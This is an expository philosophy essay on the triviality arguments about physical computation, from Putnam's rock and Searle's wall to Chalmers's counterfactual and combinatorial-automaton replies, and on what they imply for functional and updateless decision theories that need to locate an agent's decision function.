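# Triviality arguments about physical computation and the location of an agent's instances

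## Computation in physical systems and decision theories that refer to it

Triviality arguments about physical computation take an account of what it is for a physical system to carry out a computation, and conclude that on this account nearly every system carries out nearly every computation. Philosophers first used them against the idea that a mind is a kind of program. If a rock runs every program, then running the right program can't be what gives a thing a mind. The arguments also bear on a newer debate about rational choice. Some decision theorists hold that an agent should choose as if she settled the output of her own reasoning wherever it goes on, whether in her own head, in a predictor's head, or in a distant duplicate of her. Choosing this way seems to require a fact about where her reasoning goes on. If the triviality arguments are sound, either there is no such fact or it is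 useless, because her reasoning would go on in nearly every physical system.

### Abstract computations and physical systems

In mathematics, a computation is an abstract object. A Turing machine consists of symbols, states and rules for moving between them, and Alan Turing proved theorems about such machines in the 1930s without building one. A laptop is a physical object with voltages and heat inside it, and people say that it "runs" an algorithm or "implements" a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out that this relation, implementation, lies outside the mathematical theory of computation. It therefore needs its own account, which shouldn't count too many physical systems as computing. A meteorologist's program can simulate a hurricane step by step, but it doesn't follow that the hurricane is computing anything.

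Much of the dispute over implementation concerns a simple kind of abstract machine, the finite-state automaton. It has finitely many states and a rule that determines which state follows each one. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, discusses an example used by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, a machine with two states, A and B, that goes from A to B and from B to A. If it starts in A, it runs A, B, A, B, and so on.

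Other finite-state automata take inputs and give outputs, so their rules must specify a next state and an output for every pair of input and current state. For example, a lamp with a push button has the states OFF and ON, the inputs "press" and "no press", and the outputs light and dark. Four rules, one for each pair, describe it completely.

What has to be true of a physical thing for it to implement one of these machines? An early and influential answer, which Putnam gave in the 1960s and which Peter Godfrey-Smith later named the simple mapping account, has two clauses. A physical system S performs a computation C just in case:

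1. some mapping assigns states of S, as physics describes them, to the states of C; and
2. the changes in S mirror the steps of C, so that whenever C has a step from s₁ to s₂, and S is in a state that the mapping sends to s₁, S next enters a state that the mapping sends to s₂.

The rule in the first clause is an interpretation mapping, which usually applies to groups of physical states. A voltage can take uncountably many values but an automaton has only a few states, so an engineer counts every voltage below some threshold as 0 and every voltage above another as 1.

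The simple mapping account is too easy to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a rock that warms in the morning sun, passing through the temperatures T, T+1, T+2 and T+3. If T and T+2 count as 0, and T+1 and T+3 count as 1, the rock goes through 0, 1, 0, 1. By this account, it has implemented a machine that flips between two states, which is Putnam's A-and-B machine with different labels. In the evening, the same rock at temperature T would have cooled instead, but this doesn't matter because the second clause covers only what the rock actually did. The first clause also allows a mapping made up after the event.

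Changing the mapping also changes the computation. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) argues that many dynamical systems, with their physics held fixed, count as performing infinitely many different computations, depending on how an observer decodes their states. This is close to the claim of Putnam and John Searle that almost everything computes almost everything.

### Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma

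Decision theorists could ignore all this as long as they held that an agent's choice matters only through its effects. Two problems make that view hard to maintain. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes both and gives the figures below.

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first published in 1969, an agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor whose past predictions were right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise, so the contents are fixed before the agent chooses.

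In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent plays against a perfect psychological twin. They sit in separate rooms and can't communicate, and both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. Each must cooperate or defect.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

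A follower of *causal decision theory* picks the act with the best effects. Her choice doesn't affect her twin's, and defecting brings her an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. So she defects, her twin defects for the same reason, and they leave with $1,000 each. In Newcomb's problem she takes both boxes, because if the opaque box is full with probability p, she expects $1,000,000 × p from taking that box alone and $1,000 more from taking both, whatever p is.

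According to *evidential decision theory*, an agent should choose the act that she would be gladdest to learn she had performed. Taking one box is strong evidence that the box is full, so she values it at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is strong evidence that the box is empty, so she values it at 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. She therefore takes one box. She also cooperates with her twin, because her own cooperation is strong evidence that the twin cooperates too.

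Yudkowsky and Soares proposed *functional decision theory*. The agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, her decision function, which takes beliefs and goals and returns a choice. She asks which output would have the best results. In the prisoner's dilemma, her twin computes the same function, so they either both cooperate or both defect. She prefers the $1,000,000 from mutual cooperation to the $1,000 from mutual defection, so she cooperates. In Newcomb's problem she calculates the same expected payoffs as the evidential agent, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, and takes one box.

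Those two theories disagree about correlations of another sort. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but that a certain lesion gives people a taste for smoking and nearly always gives them cancer. On the standard reading of evidential theory, an evidential agent refrains from smoking because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Causal and functional agents both smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference by saying that a predictor builds a model of the agent and reasons about what she will do, while a lesion does not. Their theory must therefore distinguish things that somehow compute the agent's choice from things that merely correlate with it, and its advice in a given case depends on where it draws that distinction.

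*Updateless decision theory* is older and refers to computation even more explicitly. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) treats the agent as a program S that has access to its own source code and receives an input X. The physical universe is a larger program that calls S as a subroutine. The agent looks for every place where the larger program calls S with input X, and returns the output that makes the whole run best by her preferences. Her choice also affects the outputs of subroutines that are written differently from S but logically equivalent to it.

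The LessWrong forum's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that the agent looks for the best policy, a full mapping from observations to actions, and judges it by the beliefs she held before observing anything, hence the theory's name. In one of Dai's cases, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the agent must decide whether to hand over $100. On tails, she receives $10,000 if the predictor foresees that she would have paid on heads. Once she has seen heads, paying only loses her $100, so causal and evidential agents ordinarily refuse. The updateless agent pays because, before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100) if the predictor is reliable.

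Dai writes this case as a few lines of code. The calls to S appear by name, one of them as an argument to the predictor's routine, so an agent can find them by reading the code. A universe of particles and fields has no such labels, and Dai lists as an open problem how to translate preferences about the physical universe faithfully into preferences about a program.

### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares call the tie between the agent's decision function and the things that vary with it *subjunctive dependence*, and they explain it with calculators. Two of them, on opposite sides of the globe, are adding 6288 and 1048. Somebody who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other will display 7336 too, although no signal passes between them and their circuits may be quite different. When two physical systems compute the same function, in the paper's definition, the behavior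 of both subjunctively depends on that function. Had the output been different, both displays would have been different. (Arithmetic doesn't allow it to be different, of course. Reasoning from that sort of impossible supposition is what *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning among several agents, calls the theory's most problematic element.)

Yudkowsky and Soares count causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe in Paris who copies down what a calculator displays depends on it in both ways, since she would have written something else if the display had been different. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colors don't depend on each other, because buying a green one in Paris would have left the Tokyo one pink. Subjunctive dependence doesn't require a shared history, since an alien civilization might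 have discovered arithmetic on its own and built a calculator that gives the same sum. Errors weaken the dependence but don't eliminate it. For example, a cosmic ray may corrupt one of the displays, or a predictor may be right only 99 times in 100.

Nobody disputes what calculators compute, because their makers designed them to add and printed the digits on the keys. For an arbitrary lump of matter, the definition is only as clear as the phrase "computing the same function", which Yudkowsky and Soares do not analyze. They say in a footnote that they speak of a logical object, which decision-makers implement, only to simplify the exposition, and that they remain agnostic about the metaphysical status of computations. This agnosticism is harmless as far as the existence of abstract objects goes, since a philosopher who thinks that functions exist outside space and time and one who thinks that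 functions are useful fictions can agree about every calculator. But both still need an account of which physical things compute which functions, a point made in the Stanford Encyclopedia about platonists and non-platonists alike.

The paper's treatment of Newcomb's problem stretches the notion further. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the predictor is "not literally implementing the same decision function as the agent". She only needs an accurate representation of it, which might be a mental model, a computer simulation, or notes on scratch paper. But the paper defines subjunctive dependence as a relation between two systems that compute the same function, and notes lying in a drawer don't obviously compute anything. So either a predictor using her notes does compute the agent's function, in some generous sense, or something can be tied to the agent's output without implementing the agent's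 function.

Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, lean toward the generous sense. They describe an agent as one instantiation of a decision algorithm that may have others, and they let a predictor run the same algorithm or a similar one. They concede that there is not yet a full theory of when two algorithms are similar enough. Kocurek favors causal decision theory and remarks, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, that defenders of rival theories say little about what a "decision algorithm" is. He models it as a function from decision situations and options to expected values, but notes that for some purposes one may want to distinguish algorithms that give the same outputs for the same inputs. On that finer view, two calculators of different design could add the same numbers without running the same algorithm, and fewer things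 would count as instances of the agent.

The choice of what to count as an instance affects what the agent should do. According to MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), she should pick the output of her algorithm that has the best effects "across all instances of that algorithm". If she counts too few things as instances, she defects against her own twin and gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. If she counts too many, she may cooperate with a stranger whose choice is unrelated to hers, and get nothing if the stranger defects.

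Causal decision theorists sometimes face this problem too. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) argues for taking both boxes against any predictor that present technology could supply, which would exploit statistical patterns in how people choose. Neal thinks a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts. If such a simulation would be conscious, as functionalists about the mind hold, the agent can't tell whether she is the person in front of the boxes or the simulation whose choice determines what goes into them, and causal decision theory favors taking one box. Here too, the right choice depends on whether something inside the predictor is running the agent's thoughts or only producing a forecast. This raises the question of which physical processes are tied to an agent's output, and what ties them to it.

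## The arguments of Hinckfuss, Putnam and Searle

On the simple mapping account, almost any physical process would count as computing an agent's decision function, because somebody can nearly always devise a mapping that fits. Ian Hinckfuss, Hilary Putnam and John Searle reached versions of this conclusion between the 1970s and the early 1990s, though not in connection with decision theory. They were attacking or testing functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a thing's states are organized and not on what it is made of, and especially the version that takes this organization to be a program. The simple mapping account suited functionalists because, as *Computation in Context* (2024) points out, it explains implementation through structure-preserving maps, which were already understood, and covers many kinds of computational model.

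### Hinckfuss's pail of water

Hinckfuss raised his example in discussion in the 1970s, and William Lycan first described it in print in 1981. In the example, a pail of water sits in the sun. The water looks still, but a huge number of microscopic processes are going on in it. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Lycan asks whether this activity might by chance "realize a human program for a brief period".

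1. Anything that realizes the right program has a mind.
2. A thing realizes a program as long as events in it correlate suitably with the program's inputs, outputs and states.
3. The events in the pail are so numerous and varied that some of them might correlate in this way for a moment.
4. So the pail might have a mind for a moment.

Most people find the conclusion absurd, which gives them a reason to reject step 1 or step 2. But even if every step is correct, the conclusion concerns only a brief accident in one pail. A stubborn functionalist could accept it, much as physicists accept that all the air in a room might gather in one corner.

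Step 3 leaves open how freely one may choose the correlations. If one had to decide which events stand for which symbols before looking at the water, a match would be extremely unlikely. Putnam's argument depends on being free to decide afterwards, when finding a match takes hardly any luck.

### Putnam's theorem

In an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam set out to prove that every ordinary open system realizes every abstract finite automaton. An open system is one that outside influences can reach, like nearly every everyday object. Putnam relied on two physical principles, which Chrisley, in *Why Everything Doesn't Realize Every Computation*, quotes in full:

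- **The Principle of Continuity:** electromagnetic and gravitational fields are continuous, except possibly at a finite or countably infinite set of points.
- **The Principle of Noncyclical Behavior:** a system is in different maximal states at different times. A maximal state is the system's total physical condition, down to the last detail.

A rock is in a slightly different total state at 12:03 than at 12:00, though it may look the same. This is because electromagnetic and gravitational signals reach it from natural clocks, meaning things in its surroundings that keep changing. Putnam thought this was true of ordinary large objects, but not a law of nature.

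He then takes an arbitrary system, such as the rock, and the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07. Let t₁ be 12:00, t₂ be 12:01, and so on up to t₈, which is 12:07. For each i from 1 to 7, the state sᵢ is the collection of all the maximal states the rock passes through from tᵢ up to, but not including, tᵢ₊₁. Leaving out the last instant of each minute ensures that the rock is in exactly one of the seven states at any time.

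The automaton is the one with two states, A and B, that goes from each to the other. Over seven steps it should run ABABABA. Putnam groups the rock's states to suit, with "∨" meaning "or":

- a = s₁ ∨ s₃ ∨ s₅ ∨ s₇
- b = s₂ ∨ s₄ ∨ s₆

The mapping sends a to A and b to B.

| Interval | State of the rock | Group | Automaton state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00–12:01 | s₁ | a | A |
| 12:01–12:02 | s₂ | b | B |
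| 12:02–12:03 | s₃ | a | A |
| 12:03–12:04 | s₄ | b | B |
| 12:04–12:05 | s₅ | a | A |
| 12:05–12:06 | s₆ | b | B |
| 12:06–12:07 | s₇ | a | A |

Some critics objected that the states Putnam defines change with time. Chalmers replies that they have misread the argument. Putnam uses clock times only to pick out seven fixed sets of physical conditions, and a rock in any condition from one of those sets would be in the same state on any other day.

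The construction needs the Principle of Noncyclical Behavior because the seven sets must not overlap. If the rock were in exactly the same condition at some instant in the second minute and again in the third, that condition would belong to both s₂ and s₃, and so to both b and a. The rock would then be in B and A at once, which no automaton allows. Chrisley thinks that Putnam gives no good reason to believe that a system can never return to an earlier state. Chalmers agrees that there might be exceptions, since signals from several sources could cancel out, but he notes that a theorem about every system that doesn't repeat itself would still be a strong one. This seems right, because it is a weak assumption that a rock is never in exactly the same condition twice in seven minutes.

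Putnam also wanted to show that the rock's being in a *causes* it to go into b. He argued that the fields would break the Principle of Continuity if one combined the conditions inside the rock at one time with the conditions on its boundary at another. The boundary conditions at a given time therefore fix which of its maximal states the rock is in. A mathematically omniscient being who knew that the rock was in a, and knew the boundary conditions then and afterwards, could deduce from the laws of nature that it would go into b. Putnam held that causal connection in mathematical physics is no more than this.

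Chrisley objects that this notion of causation is too weak, and he uses an example of Putnam's to show it. Suppose that the physical conditions allow only two courses of events. In one, Smith's face twitches just as he lets a stone fall on a glass. In the other, he does neither. The omniscient predictor can then infer the breaking of the glass from the twitch just as well as from the dropping of the stone. By Putnam's standard, the twitch is as closely connected to the breakage as the stone is, although we would ordinarily say that only the stone broke the glass. (Chalmers's own diagnosis is that the rock matches one run of the automaton and not its full set of rules.)

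Nothing here depends on the machine's having two states. The method works for any automaton without inputs:

1. Pick a starting state and follow the automaton's rules for n steps, writing down the sequence X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ.
2. Divide the period into n intervals and define s₁, s₂, …, sₙ as before.
3. For each state X of the automaton, group together every sᵢ for which Xᵢ is X, and map the whole group to X.

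A traffic light goes from green to amber to red and back to green. Over the same seven minutes, s₁ ∨ s₄ ∨ s₇ can be green, s₂ ∨ s₅ amber and s₃ ∨ s₆ red, so the rock implements the traffic light while it implements the A-and-B machine. A program with a million steps needs a million intervals, but seven minutes can be divided into as many intervals as needed. A laptop running a program with nobody at the keyboard has an astronomical number of states, but it is also an automaton without inputs, so the rock runs that program too. The rock can follow any sequence because it never repeats a physical state, so there is always a new one to assign to the automaton's next state.

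Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, sets out the structure of the argument in a way that separates what Putnam proves from what he assumes:

1. Every physical object has a structure-preserving mapping onto every automaton.
2. An object implements an automaton if it has such a mapping onto it.
3. So every physical object implements every automaton.

Putnam's construction supports premise 1 for automata without inputs over the period in question, but it does not support premise 2, the simple mapping account. A reader who finds the conclusion incredible can therefore accept nearly all of Putnam's physics and reject premise 2.

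### Automata with inputs and outputs

The rules for a lamp mention button presses, but a rock has no buttons. Putnam accepted that one can't count just any event as a press, although one can group internal states at will. He therefore claimed only that a physical system realizes an automaton with inputs and outputs if it has the right inputs and outputs and the right dependencies between them. The internal states add no further requirement, because one can assign s₁ to the automaton's starting state, look up which state the automaton would enter after the input that the system actually received, assign s₂ to that state, and continue in the same way.

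This result is still surprising. Chalmers compares two machines. One outputs zero whatever number it receives. The other works out whether the number is prime, but outputs zero at every step and at the end, whatever the answer. The machines behave identically, so by Putnam's reasoning anything that realizes the first also realizes the second. The general result, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, is that each system implements a countably infinite number of automata, namely all those that produce its outputs from its inputs.

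Putnam concluded that functionalism collapses into behaviorism, the view that having a mind is just a matter of being disposed to behave in certain ways:

1. According to functionalism, a creature has a given mental state if it realizes a certain automaton.
2. A creature realizes that automaton if it has the right inputs and outputs, with the right dependencies between them.
3. So a creature has the mental state if it has the right dispositions to behave.

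Functionalists had hoped to improve on behaviorism, which, as Shagrir explains in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, fails if two creatures can behave alike in every circumstance and yet differ mentally. A functionalist would say that they differ because different algorithms lead from their inputs to their outputs. If Putnam is right, both creatures realize every algorithm that fits their behavior, so the functionalist can't explain the mental difference by a difference in algorithms. Even a human being and a rock would differ only in the kinds of input and output they can handle.

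Much therefore depends on what counts as an input or an output. In his 2022 book, Shagrir describes a dilemma. If inputs and outputs have to be of a particular physical or biological kind, such as light on a retina and movements of an arm, the rock is excluded, but functionalism turns into behaviorism. If anything that plays the right role can be an input or an output, one can treat them much like internal states, and nearly every object implements every automaton again.

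This dilemma matters for decision theory because a decision function takes a situation as input and returns a choice as output. The weaker theorem seems harmless here, since anyone who thinks that two calculators of different design compute the same sum already accepts that the inner workings don't matter. But some decision theorists also want to count a predictor's simulation of the agent as an instance of her decision function. The simulation works on a description of the boxes and ends with a symbol that stands for taking one, so these theorists can't require inputs and outputs of a particular physical kind. They have to let a mapping determine which events inside the predictor count as seeing the boxes and choosing between them, and unless they restrict that mapping, the stronger theorem applies to their view.

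### Searle's wall

Searle (2002), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, the text of an address that he first published in 1990, reaches a similar conclusion from the way people define computers. He contrasts computers with carburettors. A carburettor can be brass or steel, but it has to produce a certain physical effect, so nobody proposes to make one out of pigeons. A computer only needs things that can count as 0s and 1s, and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn did suggest that a group of trained pigeons could peck as a Turing machine. Cognitive scientists were delighted that so many materials would do. Searle thought that they should have been worried:

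1. A thing is a digital computer if someone can assign 0s and 1s to its states, with suitable transitions between them.
2. Someone can assign 0s and 1s to the states of any object whatever.
3. So every object is a digital computer.

Searle's best-known example is the wall behind him. He says it is implementing WordStar, a word-processing program of the time, because "some pattern of molecule movements" in it has the same structure as the program. He adds that a big enough wall would implement any program, including any that the brain implements.

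Searle makes a stronger claim in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) than in the address. In the address he says that for any program there is *some* sufficiently complex object that implements it under some description. This is hardly controversial, since a large enough computer would implement the program. In the book, which Shagrir quotes, he says that for any program, *any* sufficiently complex object implements it under some description. Only the later claim gives a triviality result, and Shagrir notes that Searle doesn't prove it.

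Jack Copeland proved a version of Searle's claim about the wall in 1996, though he thought the result discredited the notion of implementation behind the claim. Given a description of a machine's architecture and an algorithm for it, Copeland shows that the parts of any object with enough distinguishable parts can be labeled so that the labeled object satisfies the description. The labeling may place a register, a memory cell of the machine, in one part of the wall at one moment and in another part the next. Putnam's mapping uses only total states of the rock, while Copeland's uses the wall's inner parts. Someone who replies to Putnam that a real computer has parts, while his rock is treated as a single lump, therefore also has to say which labelings of the parts are legitimate.

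### Computation as observer-relative

Searle didn't think that the wall was his main point. The deeper problem, in his view, is that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". He had argued earlier, with his Chinese Room thought experiment, that manipulating symbols by rule isn't enough for understanding what they mean. Now he argued that whether something is manipulating symbols in the first place isn't a physical fact about it:

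1. A physical state is a computational state only relative to someone's assigning it a computational role.
2. The physics of a system doesn't include any such assignment.
3. So no system computes purely in virtue of its physics, and nobody could discover by examining a brain that it is intrinsically a computer.

Searle compares computers to chairs. We might find objects in nature that are shaped like chairs and that we could sit on, but they would function as chairs only if someone used them or regarded them that way. A heart, by contrast, pumps blood whatever anyone thinks about it. Searle allows that a neuroscientist might find a pattern in Searle's brain with the same structure as a text editor at work, but he denies that the neuroscientist would thereby have found the text editor running there.

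Searle thinks that anyone who grants that a circuit multiplies only relative to an observer must say the same about its handling of 0s and 1s. Engineers assign 1 to one voltage and 0 to another by convention, so if "it is multiplying 6 by 8" is only our description of the circuit, "it is turning a 0 into a 1" is only our description too.

This argument could hold even if the claim about the wall were false. Searle says that a tighter definition of computation could probably block universal realizability. Such a definition might require causal relations among the program's states, or a mechanism that someone can program and control. Even if only laptops and a few other things satisfied it, Searle would still say that a laptop computes only relative to the people who use it.

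The wall claim could also be true without the claim about observers. If implementation requires only that a suitable mapping exists, then the wall implements WordStar whether or not anyone has thought of the mapping, just as two walls can be the same length even if nobody measures them. For an agent trying to locate her own reasoning, the wall claim would mean that there are far too many instances, while the claim about observers would mean that even a short list of instances is correct only relative to someone's interpretation of the world.

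Chrisley replies to Searle by distinguishing being interpreted from being interpretable. Whether anyone has interpreted an object as a particular Turing machine with 25 states depends on observers, but whether anyone could do so under strict enough constraints also depends on the object. A great many objects would meet the constraints and vastly more would not, so the ones that do must have something objective in common. The reply seems to me a good one as far as it goes, but it needs the constraints, and a critic can ask where they come from. If we choose them to suit our purposes, whether an object is interpretable will again depend partly on observers.

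### How many computations a system performs

Philosophers call the view that every physical system computes *pancomputationalism*, and it comes in several strengths.

The strongest version, unlimited pancomputationalism, holds that every physical system performs every computation. Putnam's theorem would establish this for automata without inputs, and Searle's 1992 claim would establish it for any object large and complex enough. Hinckfuss's pail wouldn't establish it, because a chance match in one pail doesn't generalize to other systems. If the view were true, knowing which program a thing runs would tell us nothing about it. Shagrir points out that computer science would suffer as much as the philosophy of mind. Programmers try to replace slow algorithms with fast ones, but a rock would already be running both, and would also produce every possible answer. An agent who wanted the best result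 across all instances of her decision function would have to count every rock as an instance.

A weaker view is that every system performs many computations, though not all of them. Putnam's theorem for inputs and outputs supports a claim of this kind, and other examples don't need strange groupings of states. In his earlier paper, Shagrir describes a device with two input wires and one output wire. It emits 5 to 10 volts if both inputs are above 5 volts, less than 2.5 volts if both are below 2.5, and between 2.5 and 5 volts otherwise. If 1 means "above 5 volts", the device computes AND, because its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If 1 means "above 2.5 volts", it computes OR, because its output is 1 when at least one input is. With 3 volts on each input wire, it emits between 2.5 and 5 volts, which is 0 under the first mapping and 1 under the second. If 1 stood for cooperating and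 0 for defecting, the same event would count as defecting under the first mapping and cooperating under the second. Both mappings also fit what the device would do with other inputs, so ruling out Putnam's rock doesn't rule out this sort of ambiguity.

The weakest version, limited pancomputationalism, holds only that every system performs at least one computation. Searle claims that every object is a digital computer. If "digital computer" means something that runs at least one algorithm, his claim is the same as limited pancomputationalism. If it means a universal machine, which can simulate every algorithm, his claim is far stronger. Shagrir notes that Searle doesn't say which he means.

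People also accept pancomputationalism for different reasons. Searle bases it on free interpretation. Others hold that a computation is a pattern of causes and effects, and that everything computes something because everything has causal structure. On that view, the computations a thing performs are an objective matter, and rocks and laptops perform different ones. Chalmers accepts the limited version on these grounds. He says that every system implements a trivial automaton with a single state, but only a small fraction of systems implement any given complex one. An automaton with one state and no inputs or outputs never makes a choice, so an agent can grant that every rock implements it without counting any rock as an instance of her decision function.

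## Counterfactual requirements and combinatorial automata

Chalmers can say that few systems implement any given complex automaton only because he has replaced the simple mapping account with a stricter one. He reaches it by adding a requirement that excludes Putnam's rock, finding another object that meets the new requirement almost as easily, and then adding a further requirement.

### Strong conditionals

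Many people first object that Putnam lumps together physical conditions that have nothing in common. Chalmers doesn't pursue this objection, because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it. He objects to how Putnam reads "whenever" in the simple mapping account. Every time Putnam's rock was in state a during its seven minutes, it went on to state b, but Chalmers requires that the rock would go on to b however it came to be in a. He calls this a *strong conditional*. People already hold ordinary machines to this standard. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, gives the example of an adding machine, for which it must be true that if someone had entered a different sum, the machine would have given the correct answer.

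Putnam's rock doesn't meet the standard even for the transitions it went through. It is open to outside influences, so a slight change in its surroundings at 12:01 might have pushed it into a condition that belongs to neither a nor b. Putnam's omniscient being could deduce that the rock would enter b, but only because Putnam told it the boundary conditions for the following minute. Chalmers thinks this is cheating, because if we may specify everything that will reach the rock in the next minute, we might as well specify the rock's state then.

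The rock also fails on transitions that never took place. Suppose an automaton has the rules A → B, B → A, C → D and D → A. A run that starts in A never reaches C or D, and Putnam's construction doesn't assign any conditions of the rock to them. We could assign some at random, but we'd have no reason to expect the ones labeled C to lead to the ones labeled D. The simple mapping account allows this, because a rule about C is trivially satisfied if C never occurs. Chalmers therefore amends the account to require that the mapping cover every state of the automaton and that a strong conditional hold for every rule. By this standard, the rock has only reproduced one run, which many different automata share.

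Putnam had considered a related objection in the body of his book. On David Lewis's analysis of causation, a causes b only if b wouldn't have happened without a, and we assess that by asking which possible worlds are most similar to ours. Putnam thought that similarity between worlds was vaguer than what it was supposed to explain. Chalmers replies that his conditionals don't involve similarity. They cover all, or perhaps most, situations in which the system is in state a, just as the law of gravity covers any two masses and not only those that attract each other today.

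Decision theorists have their own reason to want strong conditionals. In Dai's coin-toss case, the agent's reward on tails depends on what she would have done on heads. The predictor couldn't learn that from a process that only happened to match her reasoning on tails, so it would be odd to count such a process as computing her decision function.

### A clock and a dial

According to Sprevak, philosophers in the 1990s generally assumed that counterfactual requirements defeated the triviality arguments, and Chalmers at first said that these requirements were enough on their own. In his 1996 paper he proves that they aren't.

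Chalmers shows that any system with a clock and a dial implements every finite-state automaton without inputs, and satisfies the strong conditionals. A *clock* is a part of the system that reliably goes through a sequence of different states whatever its surroundings. A *dial* is a part that has as many states as we need and stays in whichever state it is put in.

Write [i, j] for the condition in which the clock is in state i and the dial is in state j. A system in [1, 1] will reliably go through [2, 1], [3, 1] and so on. The construction runs as follows:

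1. Map [1, 1] to the automaton's starting state, and map [2, 1], [3, 1] and the rest to the states that follow it under the rules.
2. If some state of the automaton hasn't come up, map [1, 2] to it, and map [2, 2], [3, 2] and the rest to the states that follow.
3. Go on to further dial settings until every state of the automaton has come up.
4. For each state of the automaton, group together all the conditions that map to it.

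For the automaton with the rules A → B, B → A, C → D and D → A, two dial settings are enough:

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 | Clock at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dial at 1** | A | B | A | B | A |
| **Dial at 2** | C | D | A | B | A |

Suppose the dial is in fact at 1, so the system only ever goes through A and B. If the dial had instead been at 2 when the clock started, the system would have gone from C to D and then to A. Outside disturbances don't matter, because the clock and the dial resist them. The one remaining problem is that the clock's last state has no successor. Chalmers deals with this by assuming a clock with infinitely many states, which he thinks most continuous systems probably contain.

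These requirements aren't demanding. Chalmers suggests that marks on a rock could serve as a dial and that radioactive decay might provide a clock. Sprevak notes that one could put a wristwatch inside the system. So a slightly weaker form of Putnam's theorem still holds.

Chalmers accepts this but attributes it to the use of automata without inputs. Each state of such an automaton has exactly one successor, so any run follows a single path that ends in a loop. A person's life might also follow a single path, but unlike a wind-up toy that went through the same motions, she would have acted differently in different circumstances. (Tim Maudlin has questioned whether capacities that a system never uses can matter to conscious experience.) A decision function likewise has to give different choices in different situations, so an automaton without inputs can't represent one.

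### A record of the inputs

Inputs cause a problem for Putnam's method that a clock and a dial don't solve. Suppose that pressing the lamp's button switches the lamp between OFF and ON, and that a rock's state s₁ maps to OFF. If the rock moves from s₁ to s₂ whether or not anything presses it, no mapping works, because s₂ would have to map to ON if there was a press and to OFF if there wasn't.

The conflict arises because two different histories lead to the same physical state. Chalmers removes it by adding an *input memory*, a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. A device that makes a new mark for each input would be enough. The lamp's mapping then assigns OFF to the empty record, ON to "press", OFF to "press, press", ON to "press, no press", and so on for every sequence. If the automaton has states that no sequence reaches from the starting state, a dial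 provides additional starting points for them, as before.

The outputs still have to be right for every sequence of inputs, not just the one that occurred. But any system that has a dial, an input memory and the right input-output behavior implements *every* automaton with that behavior.

This applies to the two machines that output only zeros, the simple one and the prime-tester. Suppose we add a dial and an input memory to the simple machine and enter 7. Its record reads "7", then "7, blank", then "7, blank, blank". Given 7, the prime-tester would go through states such as "about to divide 7 by 2", "about to divide 7 by 3" and "found that 7 is prime". We map each record to the corresponding stage of the test. If we had entered 9, the records would have started with "9", and we map those to the stages of testing 9. The simple machine never divides anything, but every strong conditional holds,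 so it implements the prime-tester.

One might reply that the record doesn't affect what the machine does. Chalmers considers requiring that the states be causally relevant, but he isn't sure this would work, because a machine that really tests whether numbers are prime but always outputs zero also does a lot of calculation that doesn't affect its output.

Most objects don't have the right behavior, so the result falls well short of showing that rocks compute everything. But it nearly reduces functionalism to behaviorism, because any two people who would behave alike in all circumstances would implement the same automata, as long as each carried a dial and a video camera. A giant lookup table, which lists an output for every series of inputs, might implement them too.

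Chalmers mentions another argument that raises the same worry. Any two finite automata with the same input-output dependencies implement a common simpler automaton that also has those dependencies. If a creature's mental life arises from the simplest automaton that produces its behavior, and any added structure is irrelevant, then creatures that behave alike have the same mental life. A functionalist who wants to avoid this conclusion has to deny that the added structure is irrelevant, or stop using finite-state automata to describe minds.

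The result is a serious problem for decision theory if two instances must share an algorithm, as on the finer view that Kocurek mentions. A stranger who has a video camera and a dial, and who would always choose as the agent does, implements the agent's algorithm and every other algorithm that leads to those choices.

### Combinatorial state automata

Chalmers thinks the underlying fault of finite-state automata is that their states have no parts, whereas a computer's state consists of the contents of many memory cells and a brain's consists of the activity of billions of neurons. He therefore introduces the *combinatorial state automaton*, whose state is a list [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ] in which each component can take finitely many values. A rule for each component determines its next value from the input and the present values of all the components. The inputs and outputs can also be lists. A Turing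 machine with a limited tape is an example, with one component for the head and one for each square.

To implement such an automaton, a physical system must divide into separate regions, one for each component, with a mapping from the conditions of each region to the values of its component. For every rule, if the regions are in conditions that map to the rule's initial values and the system receives the rule's input, this must cause the regions to enter conditions that map to the rule's resulting values.

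These automata can't compute anything that finite-state automata can't. We could give each complete list a single name, S₁, S₂ and so on, and have an ordinary finite-state automaton. But the original is much harder to implement than the renamed version, because its regions can vary independently. The strong conditionals have to hold for every combination of their conditions, including combinations that never occur.

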